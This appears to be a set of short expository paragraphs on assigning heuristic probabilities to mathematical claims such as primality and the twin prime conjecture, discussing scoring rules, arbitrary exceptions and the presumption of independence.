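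Average accuracy gives a stricter verdict on a person who says 0.9 every time, but it can't rule out a single arbitrary exception. A person who has made only these three checks can't tell this plate from any other that passes them, so they should give all such plates the same probability. For random plates that pass, forecasts of 0.9 have an average penalty of 0.62, while forecasts of 0.24 have one of 0.18. But a program can easily give 0.9 to 7614829 and 0.24 to all the others, and its average is almost as good as if it had made no exception. Ruling out that program requires a reason to reject arbitrary exceptions. A preference for shorter programs would be enough, but it amounts to a prior.

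The presumption of independence does imply directly that 0.9 is a bad estimate, but the estimate it gives depends on which arguments one has considered. Checking that 7 and 11 also don't divide the number raises the estimate from 24% to 30%, so the person who said 24% has to change their answer, and the change is in the wrong direction. Everyone agrees on how to combine the arguments for small divisors, but nobody has found a rule for combining arguments in general.

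The presumption gives the twin prime conjecture a probability of 1, but it gives the same probability to the false claim about primes that differ by 1. A mathematician who says 0.95, to allow for a connection that nobody has noticed, is therefore not making a mistake by this standard. The standard provides no method for deciding how large that allowance should be.
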